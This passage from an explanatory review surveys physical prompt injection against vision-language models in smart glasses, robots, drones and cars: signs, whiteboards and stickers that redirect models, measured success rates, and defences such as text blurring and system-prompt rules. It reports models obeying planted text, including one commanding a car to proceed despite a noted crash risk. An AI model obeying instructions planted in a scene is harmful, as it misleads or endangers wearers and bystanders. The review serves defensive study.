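Kimura and colleagues found support for this explanation in 2024. They added instructions to the margins of 500 digital pictures and tested five VLMs. The attack succeeded on 15.8% of pictures with GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, on 6.6% with Gemini, and on less than 2% with each of the three open models. It succeeded more often on models that read text more accurately in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.861. However, five models are very few for a correlation, and the models that read better also followed instructions better in general, so the effects of the two abilities are hard to separate.

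Other results show that the ability to read text does not fully explain whether a model follows it. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that smaller models were good at detecting text in pictures but followed it less often. In the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, GPT-4o complied with at most 8% of the harmful requests even when the text was easily legible, while Mistral Large 3 complied with about three quarters. The smallest of the four models, Qwen3-VL-4B, complied with over 40%, so size did not reliably predict compliance across model families. Whether a model follows an instruction it can read seems to depend a lot on its training.

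Other evidence points the opposite way. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stood beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, then asked each model to choose between the object and the word. The 34-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaVA got 85% right, against 58% for the 7- and 13-billion versions. Google's Gemma 3 improved from 58% at 4 billion parameters to 82% at 27 billion, although the 12-billion version did worse than both. GPT-4o got 97% right.

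These results don't necessarily contradict *Devil in the Lens*, because a wrong label differs from an instruction. A model can reject a wrong label if it recognises the object well enough, and larger models are better at that. Resisting an instruction requires the model to recognise that the writer has no authority over it. Greater ability may help a model reject wrong labels while also making it more likely to follow instructions. This is only a hypothesis, and the hazard task seems to fall between the two cases, since a false statement about the stairs could mislead a model without instructing it to do anything.

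This could be tested by asking each model to transcribe the sign and counting successes only for photographs whose text it read correctly. The published rates don't separate those photographs from the rest. Until someone does, "larger models are more vulnerable" fairly describes these 12 models in these rooms, but it isn't a good enough reason for a maker to choose a smaller model.

### Newer models in newer glasses

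None of the 12 models was among the strongest on the market by December 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several successors, including the one described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic has followed Claude Sonnet 4 with the models described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which have better vision than Claude Sonnet 4.

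Meta's glasses have also changed. Their assistant used to run on Llama, a family that includes two of the models tested. *Meta Quietly Swapped the AI Brain in Its Smart Glasses* (Reeves, 2026) reports that it began moving to a new model, Muse Spark, in May 2026. Li and colleagues did not test Muse Spark, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes as small and fast by design. By the argument about size, being small might make it less vulnerable, but Meta also promises stronger perception in the same announcement, which could make signs easier for the model to read.

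Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal in other settings. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

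Some of this progress probably carries over to photographs of signs, but how much is uncertain, because a web page and a photograph reach the model in different forms. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with harmful requests far less often when the text was in a picture than when it was typed, while for Qwen3-VL-4B the form made almost no difference. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that resists harmful requests may still accept a false direction to an exit, because the direction does not look harmful.

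### What the wearer would notice

In *Devil in the Lens*, part of the threat is text that evades human perception, and some of the printed signs used languages or inks that the wearer might not be able to read. But the experiments measured only the models' answers. No participants wore the glasses, heard the answers and reported what they had seen, so the claim that wearers would miss the text is an assumption.

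Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their injected text is relatively explicit and visually noticeable, and they expect future attacks to blend in better. This suggests that a wearer could often have seen the sign. The wearer might still not have connected it with a strange answer, since participants in both headset studies rarely suspected an attack.

Li and colleagues showed that a printed page can cause false output, but their study had no participants to respond to it. The two headset studies showed how people respond to false output. Together, these findings suggest a plausible path to harm, although neither headset study tested spoken answers.

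### Blurring suspicious text

Some earlier defences told the model to ignore text in the picture. Li and colleagues object that a wearer often needs that text, and propose a filter, TaCo-Guard, that removes only what looks dangerous. It works before the picture reaches the VLM:

1. Text-recognition software finds each piece of text in the picture.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives each piece a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
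3. The filter blurs any piece that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
4. The VLM receives the blurred picture and answers as usual.

The filter needs no change to the VLM, so a company could add it to an existing service.

| Task | Average success rate without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 49% | 8% |
| Directions | 37% | 3% |
| Refusal | 34% | 4% |
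| Bias | 25% | 3% |
| Framing | 12% | 2% |
| Offensive language | 7% | 0% |

These are averages over the 12 models. Qwen3-VL-235B's failure rate fell to between 12% and 15% on the three tasks where it had always failed. A few results improved less. Claude Sonnet 4 still misjudged hazards in 23% of trials, down from 62%, and Qwen3-VL-30B's failure rate on bias stayed at 8%.

The filter figures also serve as a rough control. The physical results include no success rates for the same scenes without a sign, so some of the "successes" could have been mistakes the model would have made anyway. The blurred pictures show the same rooms with most of the hostile text gone. Blurring removed nearly nine tenths of the successes, which would not have happened if the models had been making those mistakes by themselves.

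The filter's effect on normal use is much less clear. Li and colleagues argue that this effect is limited because the filter blurs selectively, and accept that aggressive blurring could remove useful information, but they do not report how often it blurs harmless signs. This is a serious omission for a device that people use outdoors, where many legitimate signs give instructions, such as notices that close a staircase, send people to another exit or forbid entry. If the filter blurred a warning about a wet floor, the assistant could fail to mention the hazard, which is the harm the attacker sought in the hazard task.

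The user's request would help separate the two, as it does in Lee and Choi's benchmark for web agents. But TaCo-Guard, as Li and colleagues describe it, scores the text without using the wearer's request. A person who asks the assistant to read out a notice wants its words, even when they are phrased as commands.

A simpler defence leaves the text visible and tells the model how to treat it. Kimura and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-4V's system prompt to disregard commands in the picture and answer only the user. The attack success rate dropped from 15.8% to 1.8%. The objection about losing useful text applies less here, because the model can still read a menu or a street name. But this defence depends on the model obeying the developer, and it would probably do little about a sign that misleads without giving a command. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison between this kind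 of instruction and their filter.

The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. They call both of their defences prototypes and want them tested on more varied attacks. Like VIM-Sense, the filter uses a language model to read the attacker's words, so injected text might manipulate the filter too.

### Correcting the picture inside the model

The second defence works inside the VLM. The model's image encoder turns a picture into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent part of the scene. Li and colleagues propose that hostile text shifts some of these tokens abnormally. Their detector encodes the original picture and the blurred version from TaCo-Guard, then compares the two token by token. Where a token differs by an unusual amount, the detector moves its values partway towards those of the blurred version. The VLM then answers from the corrected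 tokens.

In principle, this is gentler than blurring, since the model keeps some of what the filter would have hidden. The team tried it on only two small open models and only for the directions task. Llama 3.2 11B's success rate fell from 0.346 to 0.076, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 0.038 to zero. With about 26 photographs, those are drops from nine successes to two and from one to none. The filter alone achieved the same figures.

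So the experiment gives no evidence that the detector stops more attacks than the filter. It was unlikely to, because the detector's comparison relies on the filter's output. If the filter misses a hostile sign, the sign is equally sharp in both pictures, so the detector finds no difference. The detector may preserve more useful text, but the team reports no figures for that.

The detector also requires access to the model's internals, so Meta or Google could build it into their own assistants. A small developer who sends photographs to a model over the internet could use the filter but not the detector.

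### No known attack on a wearer

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a physical prompt injection that harmed or misled a wearer outside research. Work on robots and cars is at the same stage. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes attacks through signs as a threat researchers are exploring.

The public smart-glasses incidents are of other kinds, and many of the people affected were bystanders. OECD's *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance* (2025) describes a modification, sold online, that disables the recording light. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* describes a woman secretly filmed by a wearer. Arntz's *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* (2026) covers owners' reports in October 2026 that their glasses had recorded private conversations without the wake phrase.

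In November, a researcher got past a safeguard on Meta's glasses and ran her own software, as Arntz (2026) reports in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*. This is the nearest case to an attack on the device itself. The bypass was difficult. It needed no printed sign, so it is more relevant to display attacks than to text in a room.

Attackers use prompt injection on the web. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. The search found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's researchers saw few of the more advanced techniques described in security papers, but they expect the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

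They could find those cases because somebody had already archived the pages. Nobody keeps a comparable archive of posters and notices on lamp posts, and a paper sign can be gone the next day. The lack of reports is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but a few could easily have gone unrecognised.

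## Text-bearing objects seen by a moving camera

*Devil in the Lens* used still photographs taken from distances and angles that the researchers chose. A wearer walks about, turns their head and may ask a question at any moment, so the camera may catch a sign that is small, slanted or blurred. Experiments with robots, vehicles and simulated walks suggest that prompt injection works from many viewpoints, but much less often when the text is far away or at a steep angle. This matters because most wearers would be fairly safe if the attack worked only from a good vantage point.

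### A street described as a library

*Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a wearer's situation. It describes PI3D, an attack on a VLM that receives pictures from a headset, robot or car moving through a place. The attacker can enter the place, photograph it and leave an object with text on it, such as a whiteboard or a poster. In one example, a whiteboard made the VLM describe a suburban neighbourhood as a library.

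For every picture, the VLM received the same request to explain what it could see. The attacker therefore didn't have to guess the user's question, but the results may not carry over to narrower questions, such as what a jar of coffee costs.

Li and Chen judged each attack by whether the VLM followed the text and whether the object looked physically plausible. For the first criterion, a language model sorted the VLM's answers. It counted an attack as successful if the answer obeyed the text or if its description of the place shifted towards the false one. It counted an attack as failed if the answer described the place correctly, even if it also mentioned the text. *Devil in the Lens* similarly counts an attack as failed if the answer attributes its information to a sign.

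A VLM scored the plausibility of each placement from 0 to 100, based on whether the object had any support, faced a sensible direction, was the right size and matched the light in the scene. A whiteboard scored well on a wall but badly when floating. Plausibility conflicts slightly with success rate. When Li and Chen gave plausibility more weight, its average score rose from 71.2 to 78.6, but the success rate fell from 64.9% to 59.5%.

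The kind of text made a bigger difference. With GPT-4o mini, an explicit command succeeded 66.9% of the time, while text that only implied the wrong sort of place succeeded 44.6%. Much of the effect therefore doesn't require an instruction and is closer to ordinary misinformation, such as a poster with the wrong date.

### Two routes through three places

The virtual experiments used detailed 3D models of an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. On the robot-like route, the camera moved in straight lines and stopped at 50 points, where it took pictures in eight directions. For the human-like route, the researchers moved around freely and recorded 400 frames, so the viewpoint changed continuously and irregularly.

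| Model attacked | Route | Office | Home | Outdoors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Robot-like | 66.2% | 57.8% | 66.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Human-like | 75.5% | 47.0% | 74.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Robot-like | 72.8% | 66.9% | 59.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human-like | 73.0% | 66.3% | 55.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Robot-like | 61.9% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
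| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human-like | 72.9% | 44.1% | 55.5% | 57.5% |

On average, the route made little difference. On the human-like route, two of the three models were much harder to mislead in the home than in the office, so the place mattered more than Li and Chen suggest when they call the attack insensitive to scene complexity. The researchers used GPT-5 to plan some of the attacks but did not attack it, so the table contains no model that was strong by the standards of December 2026.

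These figures probably don't describe one sign seen from many viewpoints. On the robot-like route, the camera faced eight ways at every stop, so a single whiteboard would have been out of view in most of the pictures and could not have produced success rates above 60%. The published algorithm also works from a single frame. Presumably the software placed an object to suit each view, or the researchers counted only the views that contained it. Either way, the rates show that text can redirect a VLM from many viewpoints, but not how long a fixed sign keeps working as someone walks past it.

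Blur, which head movement often causes, made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. When Li and Chen blurred the virtual frames with software, the success rate fell from 64.4% to 55.4% for GPT-4o mini and from 65.5% to 56.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

They then wrote text on real objects in a real office, home and neighbourhood, placed the objects by hand and took pictures from freely changing viewpoints. The attack succeeded on 55.8% of pictures with GPT-4o mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rates by location ranged from 43.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash outdoors) to 76.3% (GPT-4o mini in the home).

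Some of the 216 pictures were copies that the researchers had blurred, darkened, cropped or rotated. If every photograph had five such copies, there were only 36 originals, or about a dozen for each place. That is enough to show that the attack works on real objects, but not which kind of room is safest.

### What the defences left

Li and Chen tested five defences, four of which changed the prompt. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

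| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Tell the VLM to ignore instructions in the picture | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Tell it to find and disregard injected text before answering | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Look for geometric faults and warn the VLM about them | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Compare frames and warn the VLM about inconsistent objects | 50.9% | 50.4% |

The fifth defence prompted the VLM to reply with a code word if the picture contained any instructions. It raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean pictures and missed every attack. Li and Chen suggest that the VLM followed the injected text instead of carrying out the check.

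The geometric defence did best, but it would probably do worse on a real street. It checks for faults such as floating text, and the undefended rates in the table match those from the virtual experiments, where software can put a whiteboard in mid-air. A real whiteboard cannot float, and it stays the same size and in the same place from one frame to the next, so comparing frames would reveal no fault either.

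Similar defences worked much better in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, a fixed camera looked down on a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a paper note, and a VLM selected what a robot arm should pick up and where to put it. A warning in the prompt was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and masking all text in the picture was 100% effective.

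The difference probably lies in the task. A robot that sorts fruit can ignore any text on the table and still do its job, but an assistant's job includes describing signs. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may impair tasks that require reading labels, and wearers often ask for such tasks.

### Plausible to a model, suspicious to a person

Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) had already used a model to score realism in *SceneTAP*. They wanted misleading text to blend into a scene, and had ChatGPT rate how natural it looked on a ten-point scale. Their text averaged between 4.7 and 6.1 on different sets of pictures, while text that earlier methods had put in the centre or margin never averaged more than 3.3. The same family of models planned and rated the text, which Li and Chen avoided by using different models for the two jobs.

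Twelve participants also rated virtual pictures from 1 (completely artificial) to 7 (perfectly realistic), and PI3D's placements averaged 4.63, between "neutral" and "somewhat realistic". The participants spent about ten seconds on each picture. They used the same criteria as the model, such as shadows, size and support, and these did not cover whether anyone would write those words on a whiteboard.

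A control experiment confirms that the model's score hardly depends on the words. Pictures with injected text averaged 78.6 out of 100, and pictures with harmless text of the same length averaged 81.3. Li and Chen take this as a sign that the model responds to the object's appearance, as they intended. But a person would become suspicious mainly because of the words. Someone who found an unfamiliar whiteboard in their living room with instructions for a machine written on it would want to know who had put it there, even if its shadow looked natural.

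Participants in the Vision Pro study wore the headset and used the apps during the attacks, then rated how plausible the experience was. Wang and colleagues report averages of about 4.3 out of 7 for building and tidying and about 5.5 for shopping and walking. These averages cannot be compared with Li and Chen's 4.63, which rates how an object looks in a picture.

People's sense of what is plausible also does not reliably protect them from attacks. Participants in the headset study found some events odd without suspecting an attacker, and recognised some fakes but still acted on them.

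A model's score for a single picture therefore cannot show whether passers-by would read a sign, take it down or warn somebody, or whether a wearer would connect the sign with a strange answer from the assistant. Finding out would require showing people signs and asking them afterwards what they noticed.

### What the attacker had to know

Studies of vehicles and drones provide more evidence on changing viewpoints, but they differ in how much the attacker knows and in what counts as success. Cao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the most, including the exact picture, the question and the correct answer, which a stranger putting up a poster would not have. GPT-4o gave wrong answers 33.8% of the time with the attack text in the picture and 15.8% without it. They also printed the text and photographed it in real scenes, but only for four examples.

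In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows the machine's task and system prompt and can test the VLM beforehand, but doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. An attack succeeds if the VLM outputs the command the attacker wanted. In simulation and on driving photographs, they tried to make a drone land on a crowded roof, a car choose an unsafe action, and a tracking system mistake an ordinary car for a police car.

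They then put printed signs in front of a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked its way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign nearby. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* presents an attack called PPIA and assumes the attacker has the least information. The attacker knows the system's public name but not the user's question, and cannot test the deployed system. This fits smart glasses rather well, since the assistant's name is public and a stranger cannot predict the question. The researchers tested ten models in two simulators on question answering, planning and navigation. The attack's success rates reached 98%, but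 never exceeded 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a ground vehicle with a camera, its success rates for navigation were between 80% and 98% across six models.

These figures are high partly because an attack counts as successful whenever the attacker's chosen word appears in the output. A model that only read the sign aloud could count as compromised, whereas Li and Chen would record a failed attack. The word might also be a correct answer, since a vehicle sometimes should "stop", and the tables give no rates for scenes without the sign.

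Burbano and colleagues report how often the models gave the attacker's command without a sign. On driving pictures not used to design the signs, InternVL gave the command 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points. On the same pictures, GPT-4o gave it 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one, so nearly all of that 81.9% was due to the sign.

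| Study | What the attacker knows | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | The picture, the question and the right answer | A wrong answer | 34% (GPT-4o) |
| Burbano and colleagues | The task and the system prompt | The attacker's command | 88% and 93% (GPT-4o, robotic car) |
| *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks* | The system's name | A chosen word in the output | 95% (GPT-4o, ground vehicle) |
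| Li and Chen | The place | A description that follows or drifts towards the text | 56% (GPT-4o mini, real places) |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | The sorting task | The item and basket the attacker intended | 27% (GPT-4o) |

Attack success rates for GPT-4o thus range from 27% to 95%, with an average of 28% in *Devil in the Lens*. Much of this spread must come from differences in the tasks, the effort put into each text and the rules for counting success. Samarakoon and colleagues used 20 plain notes and required the robot's plan to match the attacker's intention exactly, so their figure is a reasonable guide to what an unsophisticated attacker could achieve. But their 5,670 trials reuse only 63 pictures, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of trials suggests.

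### Distance, angle and repeated chances

The abstract of *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* describes the attack as robust to distance and viewpoint. The results from the ground vehicle support this only at shorter distances and smaller angles. Across the six models, success rates were 81% to 99% at 1 metre and 50% to 89% at 3 metres, but 5% to 36% at 5 metres. Turning the text 20 degrees away from the camera made almost no difference. At 45 degrees the rates were 53% to 82%, and at 60 degrees they were 3% to 31%. On rough grass, where the camera shook most, success rates were 25% to 55%.

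A sign designed for one view may also fail from another. Burbano and colleagues designed signs for individual views of the rooftops, and these succeeded 84.4% of the time on those views but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for a range of views succeeded 72.8% of the time on the views they were designed for and 71.4% on new ones. A success rate for the view the attacker planned for is therefore a poor guide to how well the sign will work on a wearer who approaches from another direction.

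The best test of a fixed sign and a moving camera is a simulated drone flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs, even though the drone's height and angle and the light kept changing. The sign made a false claim about safety and gave no order, so the attack was partly misinformation, but a human pilot would have seen the debris.

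Movement can help the attacker too. A vehicle driving towards a sign gets a larger and clearer picture of it with every metre. It also takes many pictures, and the attacker may need only one of them to cause a bad decision. If each picture independently had a chance $p$ of redirecting the model, the chance of at least one success in $n$ pictures would be $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$ and ten pictures, that is 65%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but an attack with a low success rate per picture could still succeed against a camera that records continuously.

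Glasses that take one photo per question give the attacker one chance per question. Wearers also tend to face what they are asking about, so a sign elsewhere usually falls at the edge of the photo or outside it. Glasses that send continuous video, or call the model in the background, would lose much of this protection.

### Wearers and machines that act alone

These studies' findings on legibility probably apply to smart glasses, because distance, angle and blur affect a camera worn on the face as they do one mounted on a vehicle. The limits of legibility will differ with the camera's resolution. An attacker can probably also redirect an assistant without knowing the user's question. Li and Chen's false descriptions are relevant because describing a scene is an ordinary use of smart glasses.

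Such a description might not deceive the wearer. Somebody standing in a suburban street knows that it isn't a library, and would dismiss the answer as a stupid mistake. The danger is greater for a blind wearer, or for a claim that nobody can check at a glance.

The collisions and bad landings depend on a machine that carries out the model's decision. On the robotic car, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, followed by the command to proceed because of the sign. A wearer who heard that explanation would at least learn about the obstacle and the sign. Samarakoon and colleagues found that the note appeared in the model's stated reasoning in 99.9% of successful attacks. That disclosure does not stop a robot arm from acting, but it could protect a person if the assistant included it in the spoken answer.

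An error can also persist after a sign leaves view if the machine keeps its own record of the room. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers with object names in a simulated home where a robot had to fetch things. The stickers caused the intended mistake in 67.8% of 59 suitable trials, without any control over the viewing angle. The false label stayed in the robot's 3D map after the sticker had left its view, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object.

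These were wrong labels rather than instructions, and the researchers had modified the robot to use an image-recognition model known to be vulnerable to them. Delivering the wrong object also required an unsupervised robot. But an error that persists could also affect glasses. An assistant that remembers where the wearer left their medicine might store a false label from one glance and repeat it days later, when the wearer can no longer see the sign.

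## How a model reads a scene and how a person does

People usually read signs without deciding to, but someone who found instructions for a machine on a whiteboard would be unlikely to follow them. In the experiments with glasses, robots and simulated walks, VLMs quite often followed such instructions. This is partly because of how a VLM processes a scene and partly because of how its training led it to weigh text against the rest of the image.

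### From patches to a single sequence

When a wearer asks about a photo, a typical VLM produces its answer in five steps:

1. The software resizes the photo and cuts it into small squares called patches. A photo reduced to 336 by 336 pixels, for example, gives 24 rows of 24 patches if each patch is 14 pixels wide, or 576 in all.
2. An image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also lets the patches influence one another, so it can recognise a word whose letters spread over several of them.
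3. A further layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are the visual tokens.
4. The software turns the developer's system prompt and the wearer's question into text tokens and joins everything into one sequence. Special markers separate the developer's part from the user's turn, and the photo normally goes into the user's turn.
5. The language model processes the whole sequence. Each token can draw on the tokens before it, whatever their origin, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

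The model recognises the words on a sign and the wall behind them in the same calculation. *Devil in the Lens* names this joint processing as one of two conditions that make physical prompt injection possible. The other is that people tend to ask about what is in front of them, so an attacker can guess the topic of a question without knowing its wording.

A model can often tell that certain words came from the picture, because visual tokens come from a different source than text tokens and markers in the sequence show where the developer's part ends. It has no equally direct way to tell whether the person who wrote those words was entitled to give it instructions. A photo might contain a stranger's poster or a shopping list in the user's handwriting, and sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in the picture, as when a student photographs a worksheet.

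The same problem exists with typed text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a word normally has the same initial representation whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document the model should summarise. The model has to infer which from context, and it learns to do this only in training. Ordinary computers separate instructions from data more firmly, since a processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there.

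### Words that people cannot help reading

People also read words they would rather ignore. In the Stroop task, first published in 1935, participants see the name of one colour printed in ink of another, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. The written word slows them down and leads to more mistakes. The effect has held up through half a century of replications, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Children who cannot yet read show little of it, and it grows as reading becomes automatic.

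A fluent reader can't decide not to read a sign, but can read an order without obeying it. Stroop participants see a word that competes with the experimenter's instruction, and they nearly always follow the instruction. In human data that *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used for comparison, accuracy was 97.6% when word and colour agreed and 92.5% when they conflicted. People answered with the written word in only 4.2% of the conflicting trials.

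Hou and colleagues gave the task to 54 open language models, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the conflicting word 37.6% of the time. The comparison with people is loose because the models worked entirely in text, with a written label in place of the ink colour, so they had to choose between two words rather than between a word and something they saw. The models also had no time limit, so their results had no counterpart to the slowing that is typical of people.

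Some models resemble people in more than their errors. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found that 12 of 13 VLMs did better on a conflicting item when it followed another conflicting item, as people do. In one small model, the relative sizes of the groups of internal features for text and colour mirrored the human imbalance between reading and naming colours. But Hou and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce the direction of a human effect while making different errors, so these parallels are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

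The Stroop task is also a limited analogy for prompt injection. The word "red" suggests a wrong answer to the experimenter's question, but it isn't an instruction to stop naming colours and do something else. The task shows that text can interfere with a job people have accepted, but it doesn't measure whether text can give them a different job.

### Labels that override objects

Researchers first documented the corresponding weakness in image models in 2021, with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions. CLIP turns a picture $I$ and a caption $T$ into lists of numbers, $f(I)$ and $g(T)$, and scores how well they fit:

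$$s(I, T) = \frac{f(I) \cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I) \rVert \, \lVert g(T) \rVert}$$

CLIP answers with the caption that scores highest for an image. Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that a misleading written label could make it misidentify the object in a picture, which became known as a typographic attack. *QuISE* (2026) traces the research from that finding, through a 2022 study that attributed the effect to how CLIP's encoder entangles written and visual concepts, to attacks on vision-language models (VLMs) that write their own answers.

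CLIP cannot follow instructions, so these early attacks produced wrong labels rather than prompt injection. They matter for smart glasses because many later VLMs use CLIP or a close relative as their image encoder. Any imbalance in how the encoder weighs written words against objects can therefore enter at the second of the five steps, before the language model runs.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured that imbalance with a visual Stroop test. On 90 pictures in which a colour word appeared in ink of a different colour, CLIP chose the right caption 97.8% of the time when the captions described the word, but only about 20% when they described the ink. When scrambled letters in the same ink replaced the colour words, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink, so CLIP could detect the colour but had favoured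 the readable word.

The team found a matching difference inside CLIP, whose numerical representation of a picture changed more, and more distinctly, with the word than with the ink colour. Shifting that representation in a direction associated with a word reliably changed which caption CLIP scored highest, while doing so for a colour had much less effect.

Telling a model to ignore the written word did not necessarily help. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM from 2024, named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of pictures where the word and ink conflicted when the prompt only asked for the ink colour. With a longer prompt that also told it to ignore the word, accuracy fell to 31.1%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine other prompts, so a single result from this test is hard to interpret without knowing the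 prompt.

The meaning of a word can interfere with a model's recognition of its font as well as its colour. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 VLMs on identifying fonts from 15 options. Gemini 3 Flash was right 56.7% of the time with ordinary sentences. When the text spelled the name of a different font, most of the models dropped to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing.

*What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on naming the colour of a word in a picture. The question was either in the prompt or printed in the picture, with a prompt that only told the model to answer it. In updated results from April and May 2026, all 16 models answered with the word itself, rather than its colour, more often when the question was in the picture. On the harder colour pairs, the rate of these answers rose from 13.5% to 25.0% for GPT-5.2, from 8.0% to 14.0% for Gemini 3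 Flash, and from 12.5% to 47.0% for GPT-4o.

A person wearing smart glasses asks questions aloud, so the lower figures are probably more relevant. The rise is still informative because once a model had to take its task from the picture, it was worse at treating the other words there as part of the scene rather than as instructions.

### Does text beat the picture?

Questions about a word's colour or font are about the word itself. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a broader conflict, in which text contradicts a picture of something else. They took 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages, and added three kinds of text to each: text supporting the correct answer, text supporting a wrong answer, and irrelevant text. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

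To measure bias, the researchers looked only at questions for which a model gave one answer from the picture alone and a different answer from the text alone. They then supplied both. If $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of cases in which the model kept the text's answer and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share in which it kept the picture's, the text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

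The table gives results for general questions about photographs.

| Model | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy with false text added | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

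Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", which fits the open models and the cheaper commercial ones much better than it fits Claude Sonnet. Instructions had little effect here too. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image, not the text, only reduced its text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples worked far better, raising its accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%.

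Their explanation is that developers build VLMs on language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. Suppose the training data contains $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with pictures. Under certain assumptions, the upper bound on a model's expected error on pictures includes the term $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the error from learning the two kinds of data together. The corresponding term for text is $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$. Because $N$ is usually much larger than $M$, nearly all of this error can fall on pictures. The bound only limits how large the error can be, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

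The false text in that study was typed into the prompt, but a sign reaches the model as pixels. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether this matters. They gave 13 models passages that contradicted answers each model had reliably given from memory, either as typed text or as a picture of the same text. On one of their two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the passage two and a half times as often when it was a picture, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. On the other, the ratios were roughly 1.6 and 1.1, while GPT-4o and the two LLaVA models followed the typed version more often.

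When Lee and colleagues gave models a typed passage and an image of a passage that disagreed with it, the order often determined which one a model followed. On one dataset, 8 of the 13 models switched their overall preference when the order changed. Lee and colleagues present their results as contradicting the reported bias towards text, but Deng and colleagues tested text against a picture of something else, while Lee and colleagues tested typed text against text in an image. A model could favour text over pictured objects and still follow text in an image as readily as typed text.

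A sign's words may still influence a model when they arrive through a camera, which would be bad for wearers. The effect of presenting text as a picture varies, however. Lee and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests 7 percentage points more often on average when the requests were pictures, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues had found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied much less with pictured requests.

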